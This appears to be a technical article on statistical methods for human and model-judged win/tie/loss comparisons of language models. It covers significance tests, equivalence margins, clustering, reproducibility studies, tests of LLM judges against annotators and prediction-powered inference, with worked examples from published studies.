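Ten annotators who judge 30 instructions each give a more precise result than three who split 1,000 between them. If three annotators each judge all 300 instructions instead of splitting them, the number of judgements rises from 300 to 900, but the standard error falls only from 7.6 to 6.8 points. With three annotators, the standard error stays above 5.8 points however many instructions they judge.

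In an extreme example from Lee, detecting a true 55/45 split takes 1,051 independent judgements, but if all the judgements had a correlation of just 0.001 with each other, no number of them would give the same power. Lee found almost no such correlation within prompts on Chatbot Arena, but nearly every vote on a pair of models there concerns a different prompt, which is very different from a panel of three judging the same prompt.

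The extra variance matters only for claims about people in general. If the three annotators are the only people who will use the model, their habits are part of what the study is measuring rather than a source of error. Few papers limit their claims this way, though many have evidence for little more than their own annotators' preferences.

Recruiting more annotators means training more people. It also makes careless work harder to spot from the results, because the personal net win rate of someone who judges only 30 instructions is uncertain by about 31 points. Attention checks therefore become more important. *Generative Interfaces for Language Models* addressed this problem by requiring each of its 428 annotators to have an approval rate above 90% on more than 1,000 earlier tasks. The study could still measure agreement, and it reported a Fleiss' kappa of 0.525.

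## From counts to a conclusion: tests, intervals and claims of parity

Li and colleagues reported 57 wins, 23 ties and 28 losses without a significance test or an interval. A reader can calculate both from the counts.

The earlier coin-toss calculation, which leaves out the ties, is called the *sign test*. Its result is a *p-value*, the probability that fair tosses would produce a lead at least as large as the observed one. For the 85 decisive verdicts, the p-value is about 0.002, well below the usual threshold of 0.05.

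A p-value does not give the size of the lead. For that, the reader needs an interval around the net win rate:

1. Net win rate: (57 − 28) ÷ 108 = 0.269
2. Variance of one verdict: 85 ÷ 108 − 0.269² = 0.715
3. Standard error: √(0.715 ÷ 108) = 0.081
4. 95% interval: 0.269 ± 1.96 × 0.081

The interval runs from about +11 to +43 points, or about 55% to 71% as a win rate that counts each tie as half a win. If many researchers repeated the study with new instructions, about 95% of the intervals they calculated this way would contain the true value.

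### What the result supports

These counts are good evidence that this three-person panel would prefer the new model's answers to similar instructions. The size of the preference is much less certain. It could be as small as +11 points, which might not justify switching models, or as large as +43, which probably would. The p-value also depends on a few verdicts, and would have been about 0.05 if five of the 57 wins had been losses.

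The interval treats the 108 instructions as a sample from a large supply of similar requests. It would be roughly a third narrower for a claim about WizardLM's test set alone, because the sample contains about half of that set. Neither interval accounts for the chance that three other people would have judged differently.

Li and colleagues draw a conclusion about their training method that goes beyond what their test can show. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* separates three claims: that one model beats another on a particular test set, that it does so on the kind of data the test set came from, and that one training method beats another. Two training runs with the same method can produce models of different quality, so a claim about the method needs several trained models on each side, and the human study had only one per side.

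### Choosing a test for the verdicts

| Method | How it treats ties | Result for 57/23/28 |
|---|---|---|
| Sign test | Leaves them out | p ≈ 0.002 |
| Coin-toss test on all 108 verdicts | Gives half to each model | p ≈ 0.005 |
| Interval for the net win rate | Scores them as 0 | +11 to +43 points |
| Bootstrap over instructions | Redraws them with the other verdicts | about +11 to +43 points |

*Repairing the Cracked Foundation* recommends that researchers handle ties in their analysis, because two good models may differ on very few examples. A test that scores ties as 0 gives almost the same p-value as the sign test, since a tie doesn't favour either model. The coin-toss test on all 108 verdicts is more conservative because it treats each tie as if it could have been a win or a loss.

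The sign test is fine for deciding whether there is a lead, but it leaves out ties. With 2,300 ties instead of 23, its p-value would still be 0.002, while the net win rate would be only +1.2 points. A paper should therefore always report the net win rate and its interval next to the p-value.

In a *bootstrap*, the researcher redraws the instructions thousands of times, as for kappa's margin of error, and takes the middle 95% of the resulting net win rates as the interval. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, considers this unnecessary for a plain average but useful for complicated sampling schemes or statistics. In designs like Li and colleagues', with four instructions per category, redrawing within each category understates the variance within categories by a quarter, because the bootstrap measures the spread of the four verdicts around their own average.

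### When the usual interval is too narrow

The interval above relies on the *central limit theorem*, under which averages of many independent scores roughly follow a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested such intervals on simulated results with a known true score. With 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true score only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals also fell short of 95%.

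The usual formula fails worst when one side wins nearly everything. In Park's study of rewritten text, unguided rewriting won 26 of the 27 decisive verdicts in the mild stratum. The formula gives an interval of 89% to 103% for that share, which can't exceed 100%. The *Wilson interval*, one of the methods that Bowyer and colleagues recommend, gives 82% to 99%. It calculates the chance error separately for each possible true share, so its width doesn't shrink to zero as the observed share approaches 100%.

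Bowyer and colleagues use a Bayesian method for counts in four categories, which a researcher can adapt to wins, ties and losses. It first treats every combination of win, tie and loss shares as equally likely, then updates this with the data. The result is a Dirichlet distribution, which describes shares that add up to 1. Its parameters are each count plus one, here 58, 24 and 29. Drawing many sets of shares from it and subtracting the loss share from the win share in each gives an interval of about +10 to +42 percentage points.

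That hardly differs from the simple formula's result. The simulations included many true scores near 0% and 100%, where the formula does badly, so they overstate the problem for a contest like this one. The better methods matter more for individual strata, very small studies and one-sided results.

### A hundred instructions are not 300 observations

A much larger error comes from counting every judgement as independent. In this invented study, three annotators judge 100 instructions and agree on all of them:

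| What the researcher enters | Wins | Ties | Losses | Sign test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 verdicts | 40 | 30 | 30 | p ≈ 0.28 |
| 300 judgements | 120 | 90 | 90 | p ≈ 0.045 |

The extra 200 judgements only repeat the first annotator's choices, yet they turn an unclear result into a significant one. Real annotators agree less often, so the distortion is usually smaller. With K judgements per instruction and a correlation of ρ between them, the true standard error is √(1 + (K − 1)ρ) times the naive one, which treats all judgements as independent. With three annotators and the invented variances used earlier, ρ is 0.3 and the standard error rises from 5.0 to 6.4 points.

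Miller's remedy is the *clustered standard error*, which social scientists developed for data that come in related groups. Here, each instruction is a cluster. The researcher subtracts the overall average from every judgement's score, then multiplies the results for every pair of judgements on the same instruction:

clustered variance = naive variance + (sum of the products, counting each pair twice) ÷ (number of judgements)²

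The products are mostly positive when annotators tend to agree, which increases the variance, and they roughly cancel out when the judgements are unrelated. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found a clustered standard error of 1.34 points, about three times the 0.44 given by the naive formula. In a study with three judgements per instruction, the clustered standard error can be at most √3, or about 1.7, times the naive one.

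If every instruction has the same number of judgements, the researcher can average the scores for each instruction and apply the ordinary formula to the 100 averages, which gives practically the same standard error. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library for paired, clustered and many-model comparisons, all using decades-old methods.

Clustering by instruction still does not account for the annotators' habits. A *mixed-effects model* accounts for both instructions and annotators by splitting each judgement's score into an average lead, an effect of the instruction, an effect of the annotator and leftover noise. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* recommends such models for human evaluations.

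With only three annotators, a statistical model can't estimate precisely how much people differ. If annotators' preferences follow a normal distribution, the 95% interval for their standard deviation runs from about half the estimate to more than six times it. With 12 annotators, the interval runs from 0.7 to 1.7 times the estimate. A study with three annotators does better to report each person's counts and limit its claim to those people.

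### A significant advantage and a claim of parity

Many papers claim that a cheap model is as good as an expensive one. In *What Makes Good Data for Alignment?*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2023) made one claim of superiority and one of parity from the same small study. Their method, DEITA, selects training examples that are complex, well answered and varied. They compared a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 6,000 selected examples with one trained on 6,000 examples chosen at random, and with a version of Vicuna trained on 125,000 examples.

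The researchers drew 100 instructions at random from LIMA's test set because they considered the problems in MT-Bench too hard for human evaluation. They first tried Mechanical Turk workers, who gave inconsistent answers and had trouble following the guidelines despite strict screening. Four fellow researchers then judged 50 samples each instead. Two comparisons on 100 instructions make 200 pairs, so apparently each pair was judged only once, without a majority vote.

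The annotators saw the two answers in random order without knowing which model wrote each one. They could judge one answer "significantly better" or say that neither was.

| DEITA model against | Wins | Ties | Losses | Claim | Sign test | 95% interval for the net win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 34% | 43% | 23% | "significant advantage" | p ≈ 0.19 | −4 to +26 points |
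| Vicuna | 12% | 77% | 11% | "on par" | p ≈ 1 | −8 to +10 points |

The advantage over random selection is not statistically significant. Fair coin tosses would produce a lead of 34 to 23 or larger in nearly one study in five. The method may still be better, but this comparison adds little to the paper's evidence from automatic tests.

The agreement check is also weaker than it looks. On 50 random pairs, Liu, Zeng and colleagues measured a tie-discounted agreement of 77% between authors and annotators, which they called reasonably high. But 60% of all judgements were ties, and the measure credits ties generously. Two people choosing at random with the same tie rate would score about 68%.

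A p-value near 1 does not show that the DEITA model is on par with Vicuna. As Lee points out, an inconclusive result may only mean that the study was too small, so a claim of parity needs a different test.

### Testing whether two models are equivalent

An *equivalence test* starts from the assumption that the models differ by at least some margin and tests whether the data contradict it. It usually consists of two one-sided tests at the 5% level. With a margin of 10 points, one tests whether the lead is below +10 and the other whether it is above −10. Both succeed exactly when the 90% interval lies between −10 and +10, so researchers use a 90% interval here instead of the usual 95%.

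In an invented study with 30 wins, 45 ties and 25 losses, the net win rate is +5 points, with a standard error of 7.4 points. The 90% interval is 5 ± 1.645 × 7.4, or about −7 to +17. The interval includes zero, so the study has not found a difference. It also extends beyond the equivalence margin of +10, so the study has not established equivalence either.

| Study | 90% interval | Conclusion with a margin of 10 points |
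|---|---|---|
| Invented, 30/45/25 | −7 to +17 | Undecided |
| DEITA against random selection | −1 to +23 | Undecided |
| DEITA against Vicuna | −7 to +9 | Equivalent |
| Li and colleagues | +13 to +40 | New model ahead by more than the margin |

The claim of parity with Vicuna has better statistical support than the claim of a significant advantage over random selection. However, the parity claim would fail with a margin of 5 points, and Liu, Zeng and colleagues did not choose a margin in advance.

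The result also depends on the 77 ties. Annotators had to choose "neither" unless an answer was significantly better, so small preferences were recorded as ties. Only 23 pairs had a winner, and the DEITA model's share of those wins has a 95% interval of 33% to 71%. The data support the claim that people seldom saw a significant difference between the models, but they provide almost no evidence about which model people prefer when they do see one.

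Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, describes how large differences can cancel out and leave a small net difference. Two compressed versions of one model scored within 0.58 points of each other on 1,000 mathematics problems, but 9.1% of the problems were solved only by one version and 8.5% only by the other. Similarly, 50 wins and 50 losses give a net win rate of 0, and so do 100 ties, but a user could swap the models without noticing only in the case of ties. A paper that claims parity should therefore also report the share of verdicts that were wins or losses.

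Singh also examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent to the original. None had stated a numerical margin in advance, and five gave too little information to be checked numerically.

Equivalence takes a large sample. If the models are truly level, the number of instructions needed for 80% power is:

instructions needed ≈ (1.645 + 1.28)² × share of decisive verdicts ÷ margin²

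With 55% decisive verdicts, as in the invented study, a margin of 10 points requires about 470 instructions and a margin of 5 points about 1,900. Singh uses 0.84 instead of 1.28, which gives smaller sample sizes. But the interval can extend past the margin on either side, and using 0.84 accounts for only one side, so the power when the models are level is about 60%, not 80%. If the new model is truly 5 points ahead, showing that it is within 10 takes about 1,350 instructions.

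### How to choose the margin

The conclusion depends on the margin, so the researcher has to choose and justify it before seeing the data. Three studies from 2026 did this in different ways, though none of them counted wins and losses:

| Study | Margin | Justification |
|---|---|---|
| *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) | 0.25 on a five-point scale | Less than half the standard deviation of the ratings |
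| *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) | 3 on a 100-point scale | About a fifth of the standard deviation, and below the usual disagreement between annotators |
| *NOLLI* (2026), on puzzles in English and Korean | 10 percentage points of accuracy | The tolerance of the benchmark's own difficulty levels |

The audio study's 90% interval ran from +0.002 to +0.229, entirely within its margin, so the two models were equivalent by the study's own standard. Two results can be both equivalent and significantly different. In *NOLLI*, four of the 12 models had significantly different accuracy in the two languages, but the gaps were at most 4.8 points, within the margin of 10.

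Basing the margin on the standard deviation is questionable, because careless raters increase the standard deviation and so make a wider margin look reasonable. It is better to base it on the difference that would change somebody's decision. A net win rate of 10 points corresponds to a 55/45 split without ties, which many researchers would report as an improvement if their own model were ahead. They shouldn't call the same gap parity when their model is behind. The translation study also reports its results for margins of 5 and 7 points, so readers who disagree with its 3-point margin can use another.

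### Choices that inflate a result

A researcher who compares a new model with five others on four criteria runs 20 tests. If all the models were equal and the tests were independent, there would be a 64% chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level. The real figure is lower because the comparisons share the same answers, but it is still far above 5%.

The *Holm correction*, which *NOLLI* uses, limits this risk. The researcher sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. Suppose five comparisons give p-values of 0.004, 0.015, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.30 (invented numbers). Four are below 0.05, but only 0.004 is significant after the correction, because 0.015 is above 0.05 ÷ 4 = 0.0125. Li and colleagues' p-value would have remained significant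 even as the smallest of 20.

Testing repeatedly and stopping at the first significant result makes false positives more likely. If a researcher tests after every 20 instructions, up to 100, and stops as soon as p is below 0.05, two equal models will appear to differ significantly about 14% of the time. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* points out that with no upper limit, a researcher can always reach significance eventually. The simplest remedy is to fix the number of instructions in advance and test once at the end. A researcher who wants to check five times can instead require p below about 0.016 at each check.

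Choosing how to count ties after seeing the results lets a researcher pick the more flattering figure. The DEITA model's 34 wins, 43 ties and 23 losses against random selection could be reported as "preferred in 60% of decisive comparisons" or "as good or better in 77% of cases". The rules for split votes, slight preferences and excluded annotators leave similar freedom. A researcher can remove most of this freedom by writing a dated analysis plan before collecting any judgements, which *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* recommends.

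**Publishing only the significant results of weak studies exaggerates differences between models.** The same paper gives an example that resembles a preference study with many ties. On 500 questions, only the new model is right on 6%, only the old one is right on 4%, and the two do equally well on the other 90%. The true difference is 2 points, and a study of this size detects it a quarter of the time. When it does, the measured difference averages about 4 points, 1.9 times the true one. With 2,000 questions, power rises to nearly 80% and the exaggeration falls to a factor of 1.1.

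A study with low statistical power can produce a significant result in the wrong direction. Suppose people truly prefer the new model 52% to 48%, and each study has 80 decisive verdicts. Fewer than one study in 20 will reach significance, and about one in seven of those will favour the other model.

### What a reader should be able to check

Papers often omit basic facts about their human studies. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* examined 117 comparisons that used rating scales, from 41 papers at a 2019 conference. The papers did not give the number of ratings per item for 34% of these comparisons, and did not give the number of workers for 28%.

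The list below covers what a reader needs in order to judge a study of wins, ties and losses, with two of the studies as examples:

| Item | What to look for | Li and colleagues | Liu, Zeng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling frame | Source of the instructions and how the researchers drew them | WizardLM test set, random within categories | LIMA test set, random |
| Strata and weights | Number in each stratum and its weight in the total | 27 categories of four, equal weights | No strata |
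| Annotators | Number, expertise and connection to the authors | Three, no description | Four fellow researchers |
| Order randomisation | Random order for each judgement, models' names hidden | No information | Yes |
| Tie wording | Exact text of the option and guidelines | "Tie", no definition | "Neither is significantly better" |
| Vote rule and split votes | How judgements become a verdict, and how many votes split | Majority vote, no rule for split votes | Apparently one judgement per pair |
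| Raw judgements | Every judgement, or the count of each combination of votes | Totals only | Percentages only |
| Agreement | Named measure and number of shared pairs | None | 77% tie-discounted, 50 pairs |
| Interval | Win rate with its interval, by instruction | None | None |
| Smallest detectable difference | Smallest true split the study would find 90% of the time | None (about 68/32) | None (about 71/29 against random selection) |

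A paper that claims parity should also state its margin and when the researchers chose it.

If a paper doesn't report the order of the answers, the wording of the tie option or the number of split votes, nobody outside the study can reconstruct them. A missing interval or smallest detectable difference matters less, because a reader can calculate both in a few minutes if the paper gives the three counts and the number of instructions, as in the last row.

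## Whether the result holds for other people, repeat studies and model judges

The interval of +11 to +43 points around Li and colleagues' result reflects only chance variation in which instructions were chosen. The lead could also change with other annotators, another research group or a model judge, and we can't estimate by how much from the 108 verdicts.

### Other people

In the HUMAINE study, Petrova and colleagues measured how preferences differ between demographic groups. They recruited 23,404 participants in the UK and the US and compared 28 models. They defined 22 groups by country and by age, ethnicity or political affiliation, and collected 1,848 to 2,636 comparisons in each. Participants chose their own topic, sent the same messages to two unnamed models for at least three turns, and then picked a winner or a tie.

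Petrova and colleagues pooled all the votes and estimated each chat model's overall strength, with adjustments for each age, ethnic and political group. They then weighted the groups to match census data, much as a researcher would weight strata of instructions.

| Grouping | Average gap between a model's rank in a group and its overall rank |
|---|---|
| Age | 2.8 places |
| Political affiliation | 1.5 places |
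| Ethnicity | 1.3 places |

Magistral Medium, from the French company Mistral, ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those aged 55 and over. In the UK, it fell from second to tenth. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall and did best with older people. A study comparing only these two models could therefore have picked different winners depending on whether its panel was young or old.

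Some of the shift in ranks is probably noise, because many of the lower-ranked models were too close to tell apart. But noise should affect the other two groupings at least as much, since they split people into more groups with fewer people in each. Older participants may also have chosen different topics, in which case part of the age gap comes from the requests.

Suppose a new model's net win rate is +20 points among people under 35, 0 among those aged 35 to 54 and −10 among older people (invented numbers). If these groups make up 30%, 35% and 35% of users, the net win rate among all users is +2.5 points. A panel of three colleagues in their twenties would probably find a lead near +20, and judging more instructions would make that figure more precise without bringing it closer to +2.5.

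A researcher who wants to make a claim about users in general needs several people from each important group, and should weight the groups' results. Recruiting more colleagues of the same age would not support such a claim. Replacing one of them with a 60-year-old would not either, because nobody could tell whether that person's judgements reflected age or personal taste. Even HUMAINE covers only two countries.

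### Attempts to repeat human evaluations

Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2023), in *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws*, looked for human evaluations that other laboratories could repeat. This was part of ReproHum, an international project on the reproducibility of human evaluation in language research. They searched papers from 2018 to 2022 in one leading conference and one journal:

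| Stage | Papers left |
|---|---|
| The search found them | 177 |
| They contained a suitable experiment, with payments to participants under about $2,000 | 116 |
| The authors replied | 45 |
| The authors supplied enough information to continue | 20 |
| At least one experiment had all the necessary details | 15 |

Fewer than 5% of the 116 papers gave enough public information for someone to repeat the study. The number of participants was unclear in 59 papers, and the type of participant was unclear in 37. Many authors who replied could not help because they had changed jobs and nobody had kept the files.

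Belz and colleagues chose six experiments to repeat and found flaws in five. *Common Flaws in Running Human Evaluation Experiments in NLP* describes the kinds of errors they found. Some code loaded the wrong outputs for people to judge, some researchers excluded participants without a prior rule, and some published numbers did not match the data. The team therefore changed its plan and decided to standardise and correct each experiment before having two laboratories run it.

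*The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2025) reports the latest results, from eight repeats of six experiments. None of the experiments compared chat models, but several used similarly small panels.

| What people judged | Evaluators in the original | Pairs of systems in the same order as in the original |
|---|---|---|
| Readability of questions and answers about children's stories | 5 | 3 of 3 |
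| Errors in definitions of scientific terms | 2 | 1 of 3 |
| Informativeness of summaries | 7 | 6 of 6 |
| Whether a change of style kept the meaning | 6 | 6 of 15 |
| Overall quality of summaries | 4 | 1 of 1 in one repeat, 0 of 1 in the other |
| Whether a paraphrase kept the meaning | unknown | 6 of 6 in both repeats |

Five of the eight repeats ranked all the systems in the original order. The success rate for human evaluations in general may be lower, because these experiments came from authors who had kept their materials and were willing to share them.

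The scores often changed even when the systems' ranking did not. On readability, the best system's score fell from 4.71 to 3.85 out of 5. The results for scientific definitions changed the most. In the original study, both evaluators found errors in 16%, 33% and 67% of the three systems' definitions. In the repeat, the figures were 57%, 51% and 54%, which is further evidence that two people are an unreliable check on facts.

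The comparison of overall summary quality is the closest to a small preference study. It had two systems, four evaluators and roughly 30 pairs of summaries. The published average ranks convert to net win rates of +19 points in the original study, +6 in the first repeat and −3 in the second. With so few pairs, chance could explain all three results, so the original result is weak evidence and the second repeat does little to contradict it.

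If a tie gave both summaries first place, the ranks also imply about 5% ties in the original study, 40% in the first repeat and 5% in the second. In *ReproHum #0927-03*, Dinkar, Abercrombie and Rieser could not reproduce the results of a fluency comparison, and their participants were also more inclined than the original participants to prefer one of the two responses.

Belz and colleagues also list all 26 experiments from three years of repeat studies, with how much the scores varied between the original and the repeats, relative to their average. They call values up to about 10 good, up to about 30 medium and anything higher poor. By these limits, 8 experiments were good, 13 medium and 5 poor.

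Scores tended to vary less when there were more evaluators and only a few answer options. Variation averaged 16.4 when people compared outputs and 23.1 when they rated each one separately, which gives some support to win, tie and loss judgements. One exception to the pattern was a paper that used only three evaluators but had stable scores on all three of its questions. It is hard to say which design features made the difference, because there were only 26 experiments and several came from the same papers.

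When human results conflicted, the organisers had language models perform the same evaluation. The models' results matched those of the original study on scientific definitions, and those of both the original and the first repeat on summaries. The organisers caution that a study whose results differ from the models' may have been done well but with an unusual group of people. Using models this way also risks being circular, because researchers often use human studies to decide whether to trust model judges.

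### Testing whether a model can replace an annotator

*Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (2025) uses a small human study to check a model judge. Three graduate students checked whether a model's answers to 120 questions matched the correct ones. The researchers compared the students' labels with the judge's and concluded that the judge's decisions "can be confidently relied on".

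They used the *alternative annotator test*, which Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) proposed in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*. It requires at least three people and preferably 50 to 100 items that they have all labelled. For wins, ties and losses, it works as follows:

1. Set one annotator aside. On each pair of answers, calculate the share of the remaining annotators who agree with the model judge, and the share who agree with the annotator set aside.
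2. Count how often the model's share is at least as high as the person's, and how often the person's is at least as high as the model's. Equal shares count for both.
3. Test whether the model's rate is significantly higher than the person's rate minus an allowance, ε (the Greek letter epsilon). The allowance reflects the lower cost of a model.
4. Repeat this for each annotator and correct for the number of tests.
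5. The model passes if it wins against at least half of the annotators.

Calderon and colleagues suggest an ε of 0.2 when the people are experts, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers. This choice can change the result. Suppose the model agrees with the other annotators more than annotator A does on 20 of 100 pairs, less on 25 and equally on 55. The model then does at least as well as A on 75% of pairs, and A does at least as well as the model on 80%. With an ε of 0.1, the p-value is about 0.23 and the model does not beat A. With an ε of 0.2, the p-value is about 0.014. If the other two annotators gave similar results, the model would beat all three even after the correction, although it agreed with the group slightly less than each person did.

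The graduate students' study reported a winning rate of 0.67, meaning the model won against two of the three annotators. Checking an answer against a known correct one is also much easier than choosing the better of two open-ended answers. Calderon and colleagues tested six models on MT-Bench comparisons between chat models, and none passed on the full data. GPT-4o matched the majority label 68% of the time but did not win against any of the three experts.

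The test needs each annotator to label many of the same items, which rules out most crowdsourced votes. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *ALTRA-TEST*, removed this requirement. Their version needs at least three judgements per item, but it doesn't matter who gave them:

1. Draw a random sample of the items, with repeats allowed, and three human judgements for each.
2. Calculate Krippendorff's alpha for these judgements.
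3. On each item, replace one human judgement at random with the model's, and calculate alpha again.
4. Subtract the first alpha from the second and add an allowance, by default a tenth of the human disagreement (1 minus the human alpha).
5. Repeat this many times. The model passes if the result is above zero in at least 95% of the draws.

If the human alpha is 0.28, for example, the allowance is 0.072, so a model can lower alpha to about 0.21 and still pass. Because the allowance grows with human disagreement, even a model that answers at random can pass when people barely agree. Omar and colleagues therefore recommend the test only when the human alpha is at least 0.2. About 100 items are often enough for the test.

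Both tests measure agreement, but a judge can often agree with people and still get the lead wrong. Suppose a judge agrees with people on 80 of 100 pairs and reverses their verdict on the other 20. If 10 of the reversals favour each chat model, the net win rate does not change. If all 20 favour the new model, its net win rate rises by 40 points.

### How far model judges differ from people

*Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (Sharifymoghaddam, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4.1's judgements with users' votes from Search Arena, where users compare models that search the web. In 5,103 comparisons with a single question and answer, users called 20.5% ties and marked both answers as bad in another 11.4%, while GPT-4.1 called only 4.25% ties. In 1,102 cases, GPT-4.1 preferred the answer the user had voted against.

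GPT-4.1 reversed the user's choice in about 32% of the comparisons in which the user had picked a winner, and agreed with it in 66%. That agreement rate is close to the 67% at which *HREF*'s annotators matched their colleagues' most common judgement. Only one person voted on each comparison, so the reversals don't show that GPT-4.1 was a worse judge than a second person would have been.

The tie rates differ more clearly, but this may be partly due to the prompt. Under it, GPT-4.1 had to call a tie if the answers cited the same sources and gave nearly identical information, and it had no option for marking both answers as bad. Tie rates from model-judged and human-judged studies are therefore comparable only if both used the same options and guidelines.

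Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues also tried a method that counts the relevant facts in each answer and calls a tie if the scores are close. It produced only 817 reversals, mainly because it called more ties. When both the user and the method picked a winner, their choices differed 30% of the time, compared with 32% for GPT-4.1.

Newer models do better, though not on every task. Omar and colleagues tested 18 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and two versions of GPT-5.6, on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. With a standard prompt asking for step-by-step reasoning, models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset. With whichever of up to five prompting methods worked best, they passed in 95. The second figure is somewhat inflated, because more attempts give a model more chances to pass by luck.

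Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of the 20 datasets with at least one method, and the two GPT-5.6 models passed on 8 and 9 of 17. On MultiPref's pairs of answers, alpha among the human judges was 0.28. It rose to 0.33 when Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced one of the three people, and fell to 0.24 when either GPT-5.6 model did. On a dataset about persuasion, alpha fell from 0.31 to 0.18 or less with every model, and none passed.

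A model can also match people in general but not a particular group. On a dataset about the safety of conversations, four models passed when the researchers pooled all annotators. Only Gemma 3 12B, a small open model, passed in all 13 demographic groups. The other three failed among Latinx annotators.

### Whether a small human study still adds anything

The reason to keep a human study is that its errors are at least partly independent of the model judge's. Several model judges may make the same errors, because they can share a preference for a certain style or length.

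In Li and colleagues' paper, GPT-4's verdicts give the new model a net win rate of +56 points, about twice the +27 from the three participants. A reader who saw only GPT-4's verdicts would expect people to notice a much larger improvement than they did. Sampling error is unlikely to explain such a large gap, even though the participants judged only 108 of the 218 instructions. One possible reason is that ChatGPT had rewritten the new model's training examples, and GPT-4, which comes from the same company, may be biased towards the resulting style.

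The argument against relying on the human study is that 108 verdicts give an imprecise estimate. Their net win rate has a standard error of about 8 points, compared with about 0.9 for 10,000 model verdicts. If the model judge's bias were only 3 points, its result would usually be closer to what people in general prefer. The human study would be the better guide only if the bias were larger than about 8 points, and estimating the bias requires some human judgements.

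People are not a perfect standard either, and models that learn from human preferences may pick up people's habits, such as favouring longer answers. Omar and colleagues note that their test cannot detect errors that the model shares with the annotators. A current model may well be better than a layperson at checking a medical answer. If so, the human study is still evidence of what people like, but a disagreement between the model and the annotators doesn't show that the model is wrong.

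### Correcting a large set of model judgements with a small human sample

A researcher can combine the precision of many model judgements with a human check on their bias. *Prediction-powered inference*, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced in 2023, does this in three steps:

1. The model judges a large set of N instructions.
2. People and the model both judge a separate random sample of n instructions from the same source.
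3. The researcher uses the smaller sample to estimate the model's bias, and removes it from the result on the large set.

With wins, ties and losses scored as +1, 0 and −1, the estimator is:

corrected net win rate = model's average on the large set + average of (human score − model score) on the small set

standard error = √(variance of the model's scores ÷ N + variance of the differences ÷ n)

In an invented example, a judge model compares a new model with an old one on 2,000 instructions and gives the new model 62% wins, 6% ties and 32% losses, a net win rate of +30 points. On another 100 instructions, people give 45 wins, 22 ties and 33 losses (+12), and the judge model gives 60 wins, 6 ties and 34 losses (+26). The judge model therefore overstates the new model's net win rate by 14 points on these 100 instructions, and the corrected rate for the 2,000 is 30 − 14 = +16 points.

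The same formula can be written as 12 + (30 − 26). The model's results suggest that the 100 instructions were slightly harder for the new model than the 2,000 were, so the correction raises the human result by 4 points. A later refinement multiplies this adjustment by a factor λ (lambda), which is smaller when the model is a poor guide to human judgements:

λ = correlation × (standard deviation of human scores ÷ standard deviation of model scores) ÷ (1 + n/N)

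If human and model scores have a correlation of 0.6, λ is about 0.54 and the results are:

| Estimate | Net win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone, 2,000 instructions | +30 points | +26 to +34 |
| People alone, 100 instructions | +12 points | −5 to +29 |
| Basic correction | +16 points | 0 to +32 |
| Correction with λ | +14 points | 0 to +28 |

The model's own interval is narrow, but it leaves out the bias and so excludes all three of the other estimates. How much precision the correction adds depends on the correlation:

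| Correlation between model and people | Standard error, basic correction | Standard error, with λ | Human verdicts needed for the same precision without the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 10.8 points | 8.4 points | 109 |
| 0.6 | 8.3 points | 7.1 points | 152 |
| 0.9 | 4.5 points | 4.2 points | 438 |

Human verdicts alone give a standard error of 8.7 points in this example, so the basic correction makes the result less precise when the correlation is only 0.3. The Search Arena counts imply a correlation of about that size between GPT-4.1 and individual users, assuming that GPT-4.1 chose the left and right answers about equally often. With λ, 2,000 such model judgements would add only about as much information as nine more human verdicts. Newer model judges may agree more closely with people, and averaging several people's judgements on each instruction should also raise the correlation,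 because single votes are noisy.

The method requires people to judge a random sample of the instructions. If they judge only those on which the model was unsure, the measured bias will not apply to the rest. The model must also use the same prompt and settings in both sets. The correction treats the human judgements as the standard, so if the annotators are all colleagues in their twenties, it adjusts the 2,000 model judgements to fit that group's taste.
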